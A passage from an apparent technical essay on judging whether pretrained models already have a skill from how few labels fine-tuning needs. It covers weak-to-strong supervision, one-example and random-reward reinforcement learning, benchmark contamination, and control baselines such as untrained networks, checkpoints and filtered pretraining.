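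Their formal version of the claim assumes that exactly one rule agrees with the observed label and that the $m$ rules divide evenly among the $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible labels, with $m/|\mathcal{Y}|$ rules for each label. Together, these conditions mean that $m/|\mathcal{Y}|=1$, so there are exactly as many rules as labels. With yes/no labels, the learner is choosing between two rules, which takes one bit. Without the second condition, Donoway and colleagues limit what one example can add to their measure, excess description length, to the smaller of $\log|\mathcal{Y}|$ and $\log m$. For a binary label this limit is again one bit. It too applies to the average, so a single label can exceed it, as the surprising "yes" above did by giving 10 bits.

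Their larger point, that one or a few examples can be enough for elicitation, still holds after the correction. If a model has 1,000 equally likely abilities that a task might require, about ten well-chosen binary labels could identify the right one. Written answers can do this with fewer examples. In their own example, the correct response to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and seeing one response could show which kind the task requires. That label comes from a large set of possible texts, so it can carry many bits without exceeding the limit.

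A small amount of information can also greatly improve accuracy. Suppose a model considers the right rule and its exact opposite equally likely. One bit is enough to identify the right rule, which raises the model's expected accuracy on new examples from 50% to 100%. The information in a set of labels limits how many rules they can distinguish, but not how much the chosen rule improves accuracy.

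### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Errors reduce what labels carry. If each label in a balanced set has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, it carries on average

$$1-h(0.3)=1-0.88\approx 0.12\ \text{bits}$$

Thirty-two such labels carry at most 3.8 bits, enough to choose among about 14 equally likely rules. It takes more than eight of them to convey as much information as one reliable label. A model that becomes accurate after a few dozen of these labels must have had an even stronger prior than one that became accurate after the same number of correct labels.

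With thousands of labels, random errors matter much less. Suppose a learner recognises that 11 training examples should have the same answer. If each label has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 92% of the time. The learner can therefore be more accurate than its labels without knowing anything about the answer beforehand, as long as it can tell which examples are alike.

This bears on the weak-to-strong experiments that Burns and colleagues introduced, in which a model learns from the labels of a weaker one. They split each language dataset in half and fine-tuned a small model on correct labels from the first half. That model, the supervisor, then labelled the second half, mistakes included, and Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it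 could do. The models were relatives of GPT-4 without any training as chat assistants, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The score is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

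On 22 yes/no language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost zero with the smallest supervisors to more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. For the largest student and smallest supervisor on the language tasks, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

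### Random and systematic mistakes

Burns and colleagues interpret these gains as elicitation, but averaging over random errors could also produce some of them. They tested this by training a simple linear classifier on one model's representations of school science questions, using 13,000 labels. When they flipped labels at random, the classifier became substantially more accurate than its labels. They then took labels from a supervisor that had only some of the classifier's features, so the classifier could reproduce every mistake. These labels were as accurate as the randomly flipped ones, but the classifier hardly improved on them.

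A more extreme test on the language tasks included the supervisor's verdict in every prompt, which made it trivial to copy. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and even with the confidence term, from about 80% to 5%.

A student that beats its supervisor is therefore more impressive when the supervisor's errors are systematic. If a supervisor marks every long answer as correct, collecting more labels for long answers only repeats the mistake. With unlimited data, a student that fits its labels would copy the supervisor exactly and recover none of the gap. If a student still rejects long wrong answers, its inductive bias towards the right rule must have been strong enough to override the labels.

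The mistakes in the main experiments came from small models, so they were neither purely random nor always easy to copy. Students did copy some of them. On the language tasks, accuracy often rose and then fell during training, and stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap. But larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. This is better evidence of prior skill than the gain in accuracy alone. Burns and colleagues also suggest a less favorable explanation, that other networks' mistakes may be hard for pretrained networks to fit. A mistake that the student cannot predict has much the same effect as a random one, even if it follows a pattern.

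*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later proved that, under certain assumptions, a student model that predicts probabilities outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree, given a suitable measure of disagreement. It also finds that the supervisor must itself generalise well, and that too much training makes the student overfit the supervisor's labels.

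These experiments also used far more than a few dozen labels. The chess students trained on 50,000 puzzles, and Burns and colleagues used 40,000 images to repeat the experiment in computer vision. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a new linear layer on top of DINO, a model pretrained on images without category labels. It reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. DINO's pretraining did not include the classification task, so a model with good representations can beat its supervisor even if it hadn't already learned the task.

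Weak labels can hide a skill the student already has. On chess, some students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same pretrained model without fine-tuning.

### One mathematics problem

Reinforcement learning can use even fewer labels. In the version researchers use for mathematics, a model writes many solutions to a problem, and a program rewards those whose final answer matches an answer key. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely, without ever showing the model a worked solution from anyone else.

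In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on a single problem. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same accuracy.

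One of the best training problems asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The answer key gives 12.8, though 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model already got most of the solution right, and it answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts but 12.8 in only 6.3%. Given that 6.3% rate, the key provided about 4 bits of information. Training used 1,024 of the model's own solutions per step, or about 1.9 million over 1,860 steps. Every reward came from comparing a solution with the same key, so repeating the comparison added no information about mathematics.

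The count of one label leaves out the labels used to choose the problem and to decide which point in training to report. Wang and colleagues found the sail problem by first training on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's success varied during training. They also reported results from the point in training with the best test scores. The choice of problem seems to have mattered less than the ranking suggests, because 12 of the 14 problems they tried raised MATH500 accuracy by 28 to 38 percentage points when each was the only training problem. The other two still raised accuracy by 18 and 9 points, even though the model almost never got a reward on them and one had a wrong answer key.

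Much of the gain came from learning to finish with an answer in the required format. Before training, only about 60% of the model's responses to MATH500 contained a marked final answer. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any response with a readable final answer, right or wrong, accuracy rose to about 65%. Rewarding correct answers added another 7.4 points. Learning the format included learning to reach an answer at all. A second model judged the original responses without regard to format and found almost the same accuracy, so the original model had not just been leaving correct answers unmarked. In one failed attempt, the original model restated the problem and then repeated the word "Highlight".

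Changing the answer key shows that the label's content contributed little. The model reached 74.8% with the original key of 12.8 and 73.4% with 12.7. A key of 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes produced, gave 57.0%. An absurd number that the model never produced gave 64.4%, about the same as training with no reward and only a term that encourages varied outputs. All of these scores are far above the initial 36.0%.

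Wang and colleagues also found evidence of existing ability that doesn't depend on counting labels. When they put the sail problem in the prompt as an example, without any training, accuracy on MATH500 rose to 59.0%. For the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% the model reached after training on the problem. Since one example in the prompt was enough to produce these gains, the ability was clearly within reach before training.

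The effect was smaller in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from another family. Its accuracy rose from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem, and to only 43.2% after training on all 1,209 problems. Matching the full training set is therefore not by itself a sign of great hidden ability, because the full set may also have raised accuracy only slightly. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no special training in mathematics, one problem raised accuracy from 3.2% to 43.6%, but the full set raised it to 57.2%.

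*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the method to other subjects. It reports that a single mathematics problem can improve reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially written problem combining several subjects works better than existing ones. The designer of such a problem puts a lot of information into its text, so the example contributes more than the size of its answer key suggests.

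### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues (2025) improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training it on rewards decided by a coin toss, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports a gain of 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Since the random rewards could not have taught the model any mathematics, the improvement must have come from the model's existing tendencies and the way the training procedure acts on them.

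The result did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics contest. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations and leaves the question open.

One explanation is a bias in the training procedure, which uses clipping to limit how far a single update can change the probability of an output. With random rewards, clipping can reinforce what a model already tends to do. Qwen tends to reason in a style resembling computer code, which may help it with mathematics, while a model without such a habit would gain nothing. Training would then be eliciting a way of working that the model had already learned in pretraining.

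Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that test problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of a problem from MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean test, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's developers had acknowledged possible contamination from the MATH dataset. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. If so, training would still bring out something the model already had, but it would be memory of the test rather than skill in mathematics.

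Contamination is also a concern for the one-problem experiments, which used the same family of models and the same test. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without any reward, its accuracy rose by 27 points on MATH500 but fell from 4.6% to 3.3% on AIME 2025. The difference between the two results is compatible with contamination but doesn't establish it, because AIME 2025 is much harder and has only 30 questions.

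The remaining explanation is that stronger models benefit more, regardless of model family. Its supporters argue that the bias from clipping is too small to guide learning, and they report gains in models other than Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds to the doubt that the effect is limited to Qwen. A version of OLMo-2 was trained on sequences of random tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, with rewards decided by coin toss. When the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was sharply different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The training prompts contained no problem to learn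 from and the rewards gave no information about what was correct, but the instruction was still enough to prompt useful behaviour that some of the random updates could reinforce.

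## Comparison with untrained and differently trained networks

The untrained baseline tests whether a network without pretraining could have learned the task from the same labels. Counting bits cannot show this, because it only gives an upper bound on the information N labels can convey. The baseline has the same architecture as the pretrained model and is trained on the same labels with the same optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights), so any gap between the two learning curves comes from pretraining or chance.

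### Measuring the gap

The ratio of labels to threshold expresses this gap as a single number. With $N(a)$ as a network's labels to threshold at accuracy $a$, the ratio is

$$\rho(a)=\frac{N_{\text{untrained}}(a)}{N_{\text{pretrained}}(a)}$$

Premise 2 fails when the ratio is close to 1. A ratio of 100 means that pretraining replaced 99 of every 100 labels the untrained network needed. If the untrained network never reaches the threshold, the experiment gives only a lower bound on the ratio.

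In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 24 million parameters, to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. One version started from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million everyday photographs. They scored each version by the probability that it ranks an eye that needs referral above one that does not, so guessing gives 50%.

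| Labelled photographs | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 94.6% | 94.8% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| Random weights | 92.2% | 93.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |

The pretrained network scored 94.6% with 5,000 labels. The untrained network passed that score between 10,000 and 50,000 labels, at about 28,500 by interpolation on a logarithmic scale, so it needed about 5.7 times as many labels. To reach 95.7%, the pretrained network needed 50,000 labels and the untrained one about 79,000, or about 1.6 times as many.

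The choice of architecture accounts for some of the 5.7 ratio. With 5,000 labels, a network about a third the size of ResNet-50 scored 93.6% from random weights and 93.9% after pretraining, so pretraining hardly helped. ResNet-50 did worse than the smaller network when both started from random weights. A large network can learn poorly from scratch, which inflates the ratio. A fair test of premise 2 therefore also compares the pretrained model with the best untrained learner available. In Lucca's email experiment, for instance, a simple classifier with no pretraining beat the smaller language model with 50 labels.

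An untrained network usually takes more updates than a pretrained one to fit the same examples, so stopping both after three epochs would make slow training look like a need for more labels. It is fairer to train each network until its held-out performance stops improving, tune its learning rate separately, and count any labels used for tuning toward its total.

A pretrained language model can easily beat an untrained copy of itself. Suppose the task is to recognise hostile film reviews from 32 examples, one of which contains the word "terrible". A network with random weights has no way to connect "terrible" with "dreadful" in a new review, because it has never been trained on text containing "dreadful". It will probably fail, although the task requires only a rough knowledge of which words are negative. A large ratio would then show only that the pretrained model has learned something about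 English words, which was already clear.

### The oLMpics controls

In 2019, Talmor and colleagues used a stricter test with eight reasoning tasks, including comparing ages, comparing the sizes of objects and combining facts about bands or films. For most of the tasks, they froze the pretrained network's representations and trained only the small output layer that predicts a missing word. They usually trained it on 62 to 4,000 examples and averaged the results over several random seeds. Because training could change so little of the network, fast learning is better evidence that the representations were already suitable. Slow learning is weaker evidence of a missing skill, since the rest of the network could not adapt.

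The baseline for these tasks replaces the pretrained network with GloVe word vectors, lists of 50 numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. It joins the vectors of the first 20 tokens and passes them to an output layer of the same shape. The vectors were learned from large text collections, so this baseline is not an untrained copy of the model. It shows how well a learner can do with the labels and rough information about individual words, but without pretraining on how words combine.

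Another control removes the language from the input. In the age task, it replaces a sentence about two people with two numbers separated by a gap, which the model must fill with "blah" for "older" or "ya" for "younger". If a model learns this version as quickly as the one with sentences, it is not relying much on its understanding of those sentences.

The results for comparing ages are below. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The last column gives the average loss in accuracy when the sentence is missing, weighted toward small training sets.

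| Model | Accuracy with no training | Weighted average | Maximum | Points lost without the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98% | 98% | 100% | 51 |
| BERT with whole-word masking | 70% | 82% | 100% | 15 |
| RoBERTa-base | 68% | 75% | 91% | 25 |
| BERT-large | 50% | 52% | 57% | 0 |
| BERT-base | 49% | 49% | 50% | 0 |
| Word vectors only | 49% | 58% | 79% | 0 |

RoBERTa-large and BERT with whole-word masking both reached 100%, but in the control without the sentence, RoBERTa-large fell to chance while the BERT model's weighted average was still about 67%, higher than the 58% for word vectors. The BERT model seems to have learned much of the task during fine-tuning, by fitting its output layer to the two numbers. Pretraining may still have helped by representing numbers in a way that makes them easy to compare, but that is different from already having the skill.

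Talmor and colleagues also tried training only the last part of the output layer. RoBERTa-large still reached 100%, while the BERT model's maximum fell to 85%. This fits the same interpretation, since the BERT model's representations needed more adjustment to produce the right answer.

The weaker models also look worse against the baseline than against guessing. RoBERTa-base reached 91%, only 12 points more than word vectors achieved with the same labels. BERT-large peaked at 57%, well below the baseline. Its accuracy didn't fall when the sentence was missing, but only because it had learned almost nothing with the sentence present. Sensitivity to language is therefore informative only for a model that succeeds at the task.

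On another task, models had to choose among five words from "never" to "always" to complete sentences such as one about whether chickens have horns. They scored 10–22% before training, when guessing would give 20%, and 53–57% after it. Word vectors, used as a control, reached 56%, so the models' improvement was almost no evidence of prior skill. Talmor and colleagues judged that all the models did poorly compared with the controls on four of the eight tasks.

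Even RoBERTa-large's 98% score without training on the task reflects a narrower skill than comparing numbers. When the sentence gave two birth years, the model correctly identified the older person 76% of the time. When the sentence was about birth years but the numbers looked like ages, it scored 12%, because it still treated them as ages.

### How the advantage changes with more data

The gap between a pretrained and an untrained network depends heavily on how many labelled examples are used to measure it. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, showed this with LSTMs, which transformers have since largely replaced in language modelling. They froze each network and trained a small classifier on its internal states to tag every word in a sentence. One set of tags gave parts of speech, and the other had 1,327 tags describing how a word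 combines with its neighbours.

With all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, a network with random weights came within 3 percentage points of the best pretrained network on parts of speech and within 8 on the finer tags. With 1% of the data, it scored below every pretrained network and even below the rule of giving each word its most frequent tag, which scored 62.3% on the finer tags. With the same cut in data, the best pretrained network lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer tags.

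Zhang and Bowman suggest that the untrained network did well with many labels because its internal states still recorded which words were nearby, which let the classifier memorise combinations of words and their tags. They also found that a classifier could identify neighbouring words more accurately from untrained networks than from any of the trained ones. An untrained network's result with a large training set therefore cannot serve as the baseline at N = 32. Even the 1% sample had about 500 sentences with a label on every word, far more than a few dozen labels.

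Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, turned the comparison into a formula. They trained transformers of many sizes to predict Python code, some from scratch and others after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they asked how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They call this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$. When fine-tuning data are scarce, it follows

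$$D_T=k\,D_F^{\,\alpha}\,P^{\,\beta}$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and $P$ is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, they estimated $k=19{,}000$, $\alpha=0.18$ and $\beta=0.38$. The from-scratch model needs $D_F+D_T$ characters to match a model fine-tuned on $D_F$, so

$$\frac{D_F+D_T}{D_F}$$

is the ratio of labels to threshold with characters in place of labels.

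For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python (roughly the length of a short novel), the formula gives a $D_T$ of about 142 million characters, or about 475 times $D_F$. In the example that Hernandez and colleagues read off their curves, $D_T$ is about 1,000 times $D_F$, so the formula can be off by a factor of two. With ten times as much Python, $D_T$ rises by only half and the ratio drops to about 73.

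Pretraining thus acts much like a nearly fixed amount of extra data. If it were equivalent to exactly 16,000 extra labels, the ratio would be about 500 at 32 labels and 9 at 2,000, even though the model's starting point would be the same in both cases. A very large ratio at a few dozen labels is partly a result of dividing by a small number, so it helps to report the difference in labels as well.

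The formula also implies that making a model ten times larger helps about as much as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data. This agrees with the weak evidence from Mallen and Belrose that larger models need fewer labels. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolate to a model the size of GPT-3 fine-tuned on a single character of Python, and estimate that pretraining on text is equivalent to about 370 million characters of Python, though they call this calculation speculative.

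With abundant data, pretraining can hurt. Small models pretrained on text were worse at Python than the same models trained from scratch, even with much more Python than they needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the pretrained weights seem to have become less able to adapt. They tested only Python, and measured how well the models predicted code, not how well they learned from labels. They also hadn't tuned their training settings for small datasets.

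Later work has extended the formula. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits the error after fine-tuning, $L$, to the amount of pretraining data $p$ and fine-tuning data $f$, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters:

$$L=(A\,p^{-\alpha}+G)\,f^{-\beta}+E$$

Here $E$ is the error that no amount of data removes, and $G$ is the transfer gap, the need for fine-tuning that remains however long pretraining continues. A small $G$ means the pretraining data prepare the model well for the target. For image models, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that the amount of pretraining data affects performance most, followed by model size, while the amount of fine-tuning data has a comparatively modest effect. These laws can help predict a learning curve, but they combine everything pretraining supplies into one quantity, so a model that already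 had the skill could have the same $D_T$ as one that was only quick to learn it.

### Gains that are not knowledge of the task

Some of what a network learns in pretraining would help with almost any task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) note in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that many image networks develop similar first layers, with detectors for edges and patches of colour, whatever images they train on. A network with these detectors needs fewer labels to learn to recognise eye disease, even if it has learned nothing about eyes.

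Pretraining also leaves the weights at a scale that makes further training easier. Raghu and colleagues isolated this effect by replacing the weights in each layer of a pretrained ResNet-50 with random draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. This destroys every learned feature but keeps the scale. With 10,000 retinal photographs, the network scored 94.4%, compared with 93.3% from ordinary random weights and 94.8% from the real pretrained weights, so the scale alone recovered 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained from pretraining.

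By interpolation, the rescaled network needs about 13,000 labels to reach 94.6%, compared with 28,500 for a network with ordinary random weights and 5,000 for the pretrained network. The ratio of 5.7 between the last two is the product of a factor of about 2.1 for the scale of the weights and about 2.7 for everything else. These factors are rough because the differences in score are small, and at 100,000 labels the rescaled network had no advantage.

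In another of their experiments, edge detectors generated from a formula sped up training as much as the first layer of an ImageNet-pretrained network did, so that part of the benefit did not require pretraining.

The effect of scale does not appear in every study. *Targeted transfer learning to improve performance in small medical physics datasets* (2019) repeated the resampling on small datasets, found no significant improvement over the default starting weights in PyTorch, a common software library, and concluded that features matter when data are scarce. *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026) likewise finds that resampled weights fall short of ImageNet pretraining in models that generate medical images. The size of the effect probably depends on how well the default weights suit the network.

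The 2026 experiments also tested whether more relevant pretraining would help. A model pretrained on medical scans did worse at generating single-channel brain scans than one pretrained on everyday photographs. On a harder version of the task with several image channels, direct transfer from photographs gave an error score of 40.2. Adding medical training in between raised it to 50.9 or 75.4, depending on the scans. At least in this setting, pretraining helped for reasons other than familiarity with the subject.

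Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, went further and made the learned features useless. They cut the images of a new task into square blocks and shuffled them, shrinking the blocks down to single pixels. Shuffling single pixels destroys every shape and edge and preserves only the overall distribution of pixel values. They trained networks on the shuffled images, starting some from ImageNet weights and others from random weights.

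For photographs and clip art, the relative gain in accuracy from pretraining shrank as the blocks became smaller, as one would expect if the network had been reusing visual features. The gain did not shrink for quick line drawings, which look little like ImageNet photographs. The pretrained networks also fitted the training images at a fairly steady speed whatever the block size, while the untrained ones became much slower as the blocks became smaller. Much of the gain in speed therefore did not depend on visual features. If a researcher trains both networks for the same short time, some of this difference in speed will appear in their learning curves as a difference in how many labels they need.

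Pretraining also narrows the range of solutions that training reaches. Neyshabur and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the line drawings and measured the distance between the weights of each pair. The distance was 219 when both networks started from ImageNet weights and 777 when both started from random weights. Blending the weights of the two pretrained networks gave a network that worked about as well as either, but blending the two that started from random weights did not. The pretrained networks also tended to make the same mistakes. Pretraining therefore acted as an inductive bias, even on images it had done little to prepare the networks for.

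Language models gain from pretraining on meaningless text too. In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) pretrained models on documents of random character strings and then fine-tuned them to summarise real articles. These models nearly matched models pretrained on real text. One possible reason is that a summariser has to select and copy parts of its input, which a network can learn to do from meaningless text.

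Wu, Li and Liang (2022) measured such gains across six tasks in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*. Pretraining on LIME, the best of three existing sets of artificial exercises, gave on average 67% of the benefit of pretraining on natural data. A single simple exercise, based on finding the distinct symbols in a sequence, gave 65%. Starting from random weights that matched the statistics of a synthetically pretrained network gave 39%.

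These percentages measure performance after fine-tuning, so they don't translate directly into the number of labels needed to reach a threshold. They also cannot apply to every task. Random strings contain no information about which country a village is in, so nonsense pretraining could not have produced the results of Ye and colleagues, whose models answered questions about facts they had already memorised. This alternative explanation is more plausible for rules and formats than for isolated facts.

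In some cases, a pretrained network appears to learn something new from little data. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) examined an ImageNet network as it was trained on photographs of celebrities. Detectors for facial features appeared after only 100 to 600 images, and the higher layers had rarely contained similar detectors before. The study concludes that the network acquired them during fine-tuning. It also found that some face detectors had developed directly from existing ones, so pretraining had contributed to what the network learned.

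According to *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022), a network also reuses more of its pretrained layers when it has less data, because it starts adapting at a later layer. The weights stayed closest to their pretrained values where pretraining helped most. Learning from few labels therefore probably relies heavily on existing features, but a feature can be useful for a task without being part of a skill at it.

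### Better controls

A network that shares more of the pretrained model's history is a better control than an untrained network, because it leaves fewer explanations for any gap between the control and the pretrained model. The table ranks the controls from weakest to strongest. Each control rules out the corresponding alternative explanation only if the pretrained model still needs far fewer labels than the control does.

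| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random weights | The labels alone were enough to teach the task to this architecture |
| Random weights with pretrained statistics | The gain came from the scale of the weights |
| Pretraining on unrelated or synthetic data | The gain came from benefits that almost any pretraining provides |
| An earlier checkpoint of the same model | The gain came from what the model had learned by that point |
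| A model pretrained without the relevant data | The gain came from the rest of the pretraining data |

Resampling the weights takes little effort because it requires only the pretrained model. Researchers should do it routinely whenever they report an untrained baseline. However, it destroys everything the layers learned to do together, so it does not test for general abilities such as copying a word from earlier in the input.

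Pretraining on unrelated data does test for these, provided that the control has the same architecture and a similar amount of training. Choosing the data is difficult. Random symbols don't teach the control English vocabulary or grammar, so the real model will still have an advantage on an English task for reasons that have little to do with the skill. Text on other subjects makes a stricter control. A similar check that takes less compute is to train the pretrained model on examples with arbitrary labels and measure how quickly it learns a pairing that pretraining could not have taught it.

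An earlier checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining. It has the same architecture and has trained on the same kind of data, and some developers publish such copies. If the final model needs 32 labels and a checkpoint from halfway through needs 1,000, the model gained something useful in the second half of pretraining. But many abilities improve together over that period, so what it gained may not be the skill in question.

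It is also hard to confirm that a checkpoint lacks the skill. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) tested checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, before and after fine-tuning. On MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with four examples in the prompt stayed flat throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones. Sun and Dredze conclude that the model was improving in a way that only fine-tuning revealed. The flat accuracy before fine-tuning doesn't show whether the model was acquiring the skill itself or only better representations for learning it, since it might have been either.

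The choice of checkpoint can help separate an existing skill from easier optimisation. When Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned image networks from different points in pretraining, the gain in training speed began to level off around the tenth checkpoint, but accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about the sixtieth. A checkpoint between these two already has most of the gain in speed, so any further saving in labels is less likely to come from easier optimisation.

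Premise 2 requires a pretrained network that lacks one skill, and the closest match is a model pretrained without the relevant data. It needs to match the original in size, training time and total amount of data. This requires a second pretraining run, so most researchers can do it only with small models. Others remove a skill from a finished model and measure how quickly the model relearns it, although removal may leave traces that a model trained without the skill would not have.

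An experiment by Hernandez and colleagues shows how hard it is to be sure that the relevant data are absent. Their English text came partly from the web and may have included some Python. Before fine-tuning, their larger models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. To check whether hidden Python explained this, they added Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If the text had already contained that much, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, so they concluded that most of the original benefit came from English.

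This conclusion is less secure than it looks because Python that the filter missed could have given the control much of the knowledge it was supposed to lack. The added Python raised the effective amount of data by 3.5 times its own size. If the hidden Python had the same effect per character, it could have explained the entire original result by making up about 0.09% of the text. Hernandez and colleagues did not measure how much Python the text contained.

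Filtering also works only for skills whose training data can be separated from the rest. A developer can try to remove a programming language or a branch of virology, but not negation or the comparison of quantities, which appear in almost every kind of text. Removing the data on a subject takes away both the skill and the representations that would make the skill easy to learn. If the filtered model needs many more labels, the removed data mattered, but a test without fine-tuning is still needed to find out whether the original model had the finished skill.

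Despite these limits, the comparison can change the interpretation of a fast learning curve. Suppose that a model needs 32 labels to reach 90% accuracy, its untrained copy needs 30,000, and a model pretrained without any text on the subject needs 64. Text on the subject then accounts for only a factor of 2 in the more than 900-fold difference between the model and its untrained copy. The remaining factor of almost 470 comes from pretraining on other things. Without the third model, the whole difference could be mistaken for evidence of prior skill.

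## Easy tasks and shortcuts

Premise 2 fails on easy tasks, such as picking out the messages that contain a web address, because almost any model can learn them from few labels. Learning such a task quickly is therefore weak evidence that a model already had the skill. The evidence is weaker the more often a model without the skill would learn just as quickly.

### The weight of a fast curve

Suppose a researcher calls a curve fast if the model reaches 90% held-out accuracy within 32 labels. Let $F$ stand for a fast curve and $S$ for the model having had the skill before fine-tuning. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

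$$\frac{P(S\mid F)}{P(\text{not }S\mid F)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not }S)}\times\frac{P(F\mid S)}{P(F\mid \text{not }S)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds the researcher gave before seeing the curve. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast curve if the skill was present | 0.9 | 0.9 |
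| Chance of a fast curve if the skill was absent | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 45 |
| Probability of the skill, starting from 50% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Probability of the skill, starting from 10% | 0.14 | 0.83 |

A model with the skill does equally well in both columns. The columns differ only in how likely a model without the skill is to learn quickly, and premise 2 amounts to assuming that this chance is close to zero.

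Often the researcher doesn't know which column applies. If they weight the columns equally, a model without the skill has a 0.31 chance of producing a fast curve, and seeing one raises the probability that the model already had the skill from 50% to only 74%. So even moderate doubt about whether a task is hard removes most of the evidence that a fast curve provides.

Repeating the test on more easy tasks adds less evidence than it seems to. Ten fast learning curves on easy tests of the same skill, each with a ratio of 1.5, would together give a ratio of about 58 if they were independent. But a model that learns one task quickly for some general reason will probably learn the other nine quickly too. Measuring in bits has the same problem, because a learner that masters an easy task after a few labels also has a low excess description length, the measure that Donoway and colleagues propose.

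### Three sources of ease

A task can be easy because its rule, like the one about web addresses, is simple for almost any learner. Whether a rule counts as simple also depends on the number of labels. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks tagged parts of speech well with 50,000 labeled sentences but badly with 500.

A task can also be easy because the data contain a shortcut, even if the skill itself is hard. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) notes that shortcut features are often simpler than the pattern the task is meant to test, and finds that networks rely mainly on these features even when there are only a few.

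Finally, a rule may be simple only in the pretrained representation. An untrained network would need many labels to recognise sarcasm. But if pretraining has already produced an internal feature that is high for sarcastic sentences, fine-tuning only has to connect that feature to the output. Consistent with this, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence on a model's decisions could be predicted from how easy it was to extract after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contained.

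Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether this last kind of ease is a confound or latent competence. The case for competence is that the hard part of recognising sarcasm is getting from the words to the feature, which the model learned to do in pretraining, and the labels only connected that feature to the right answer. Similarly, a person who has always recognised sarcasm but has never had to label it already has the skill in any ordinary sense.

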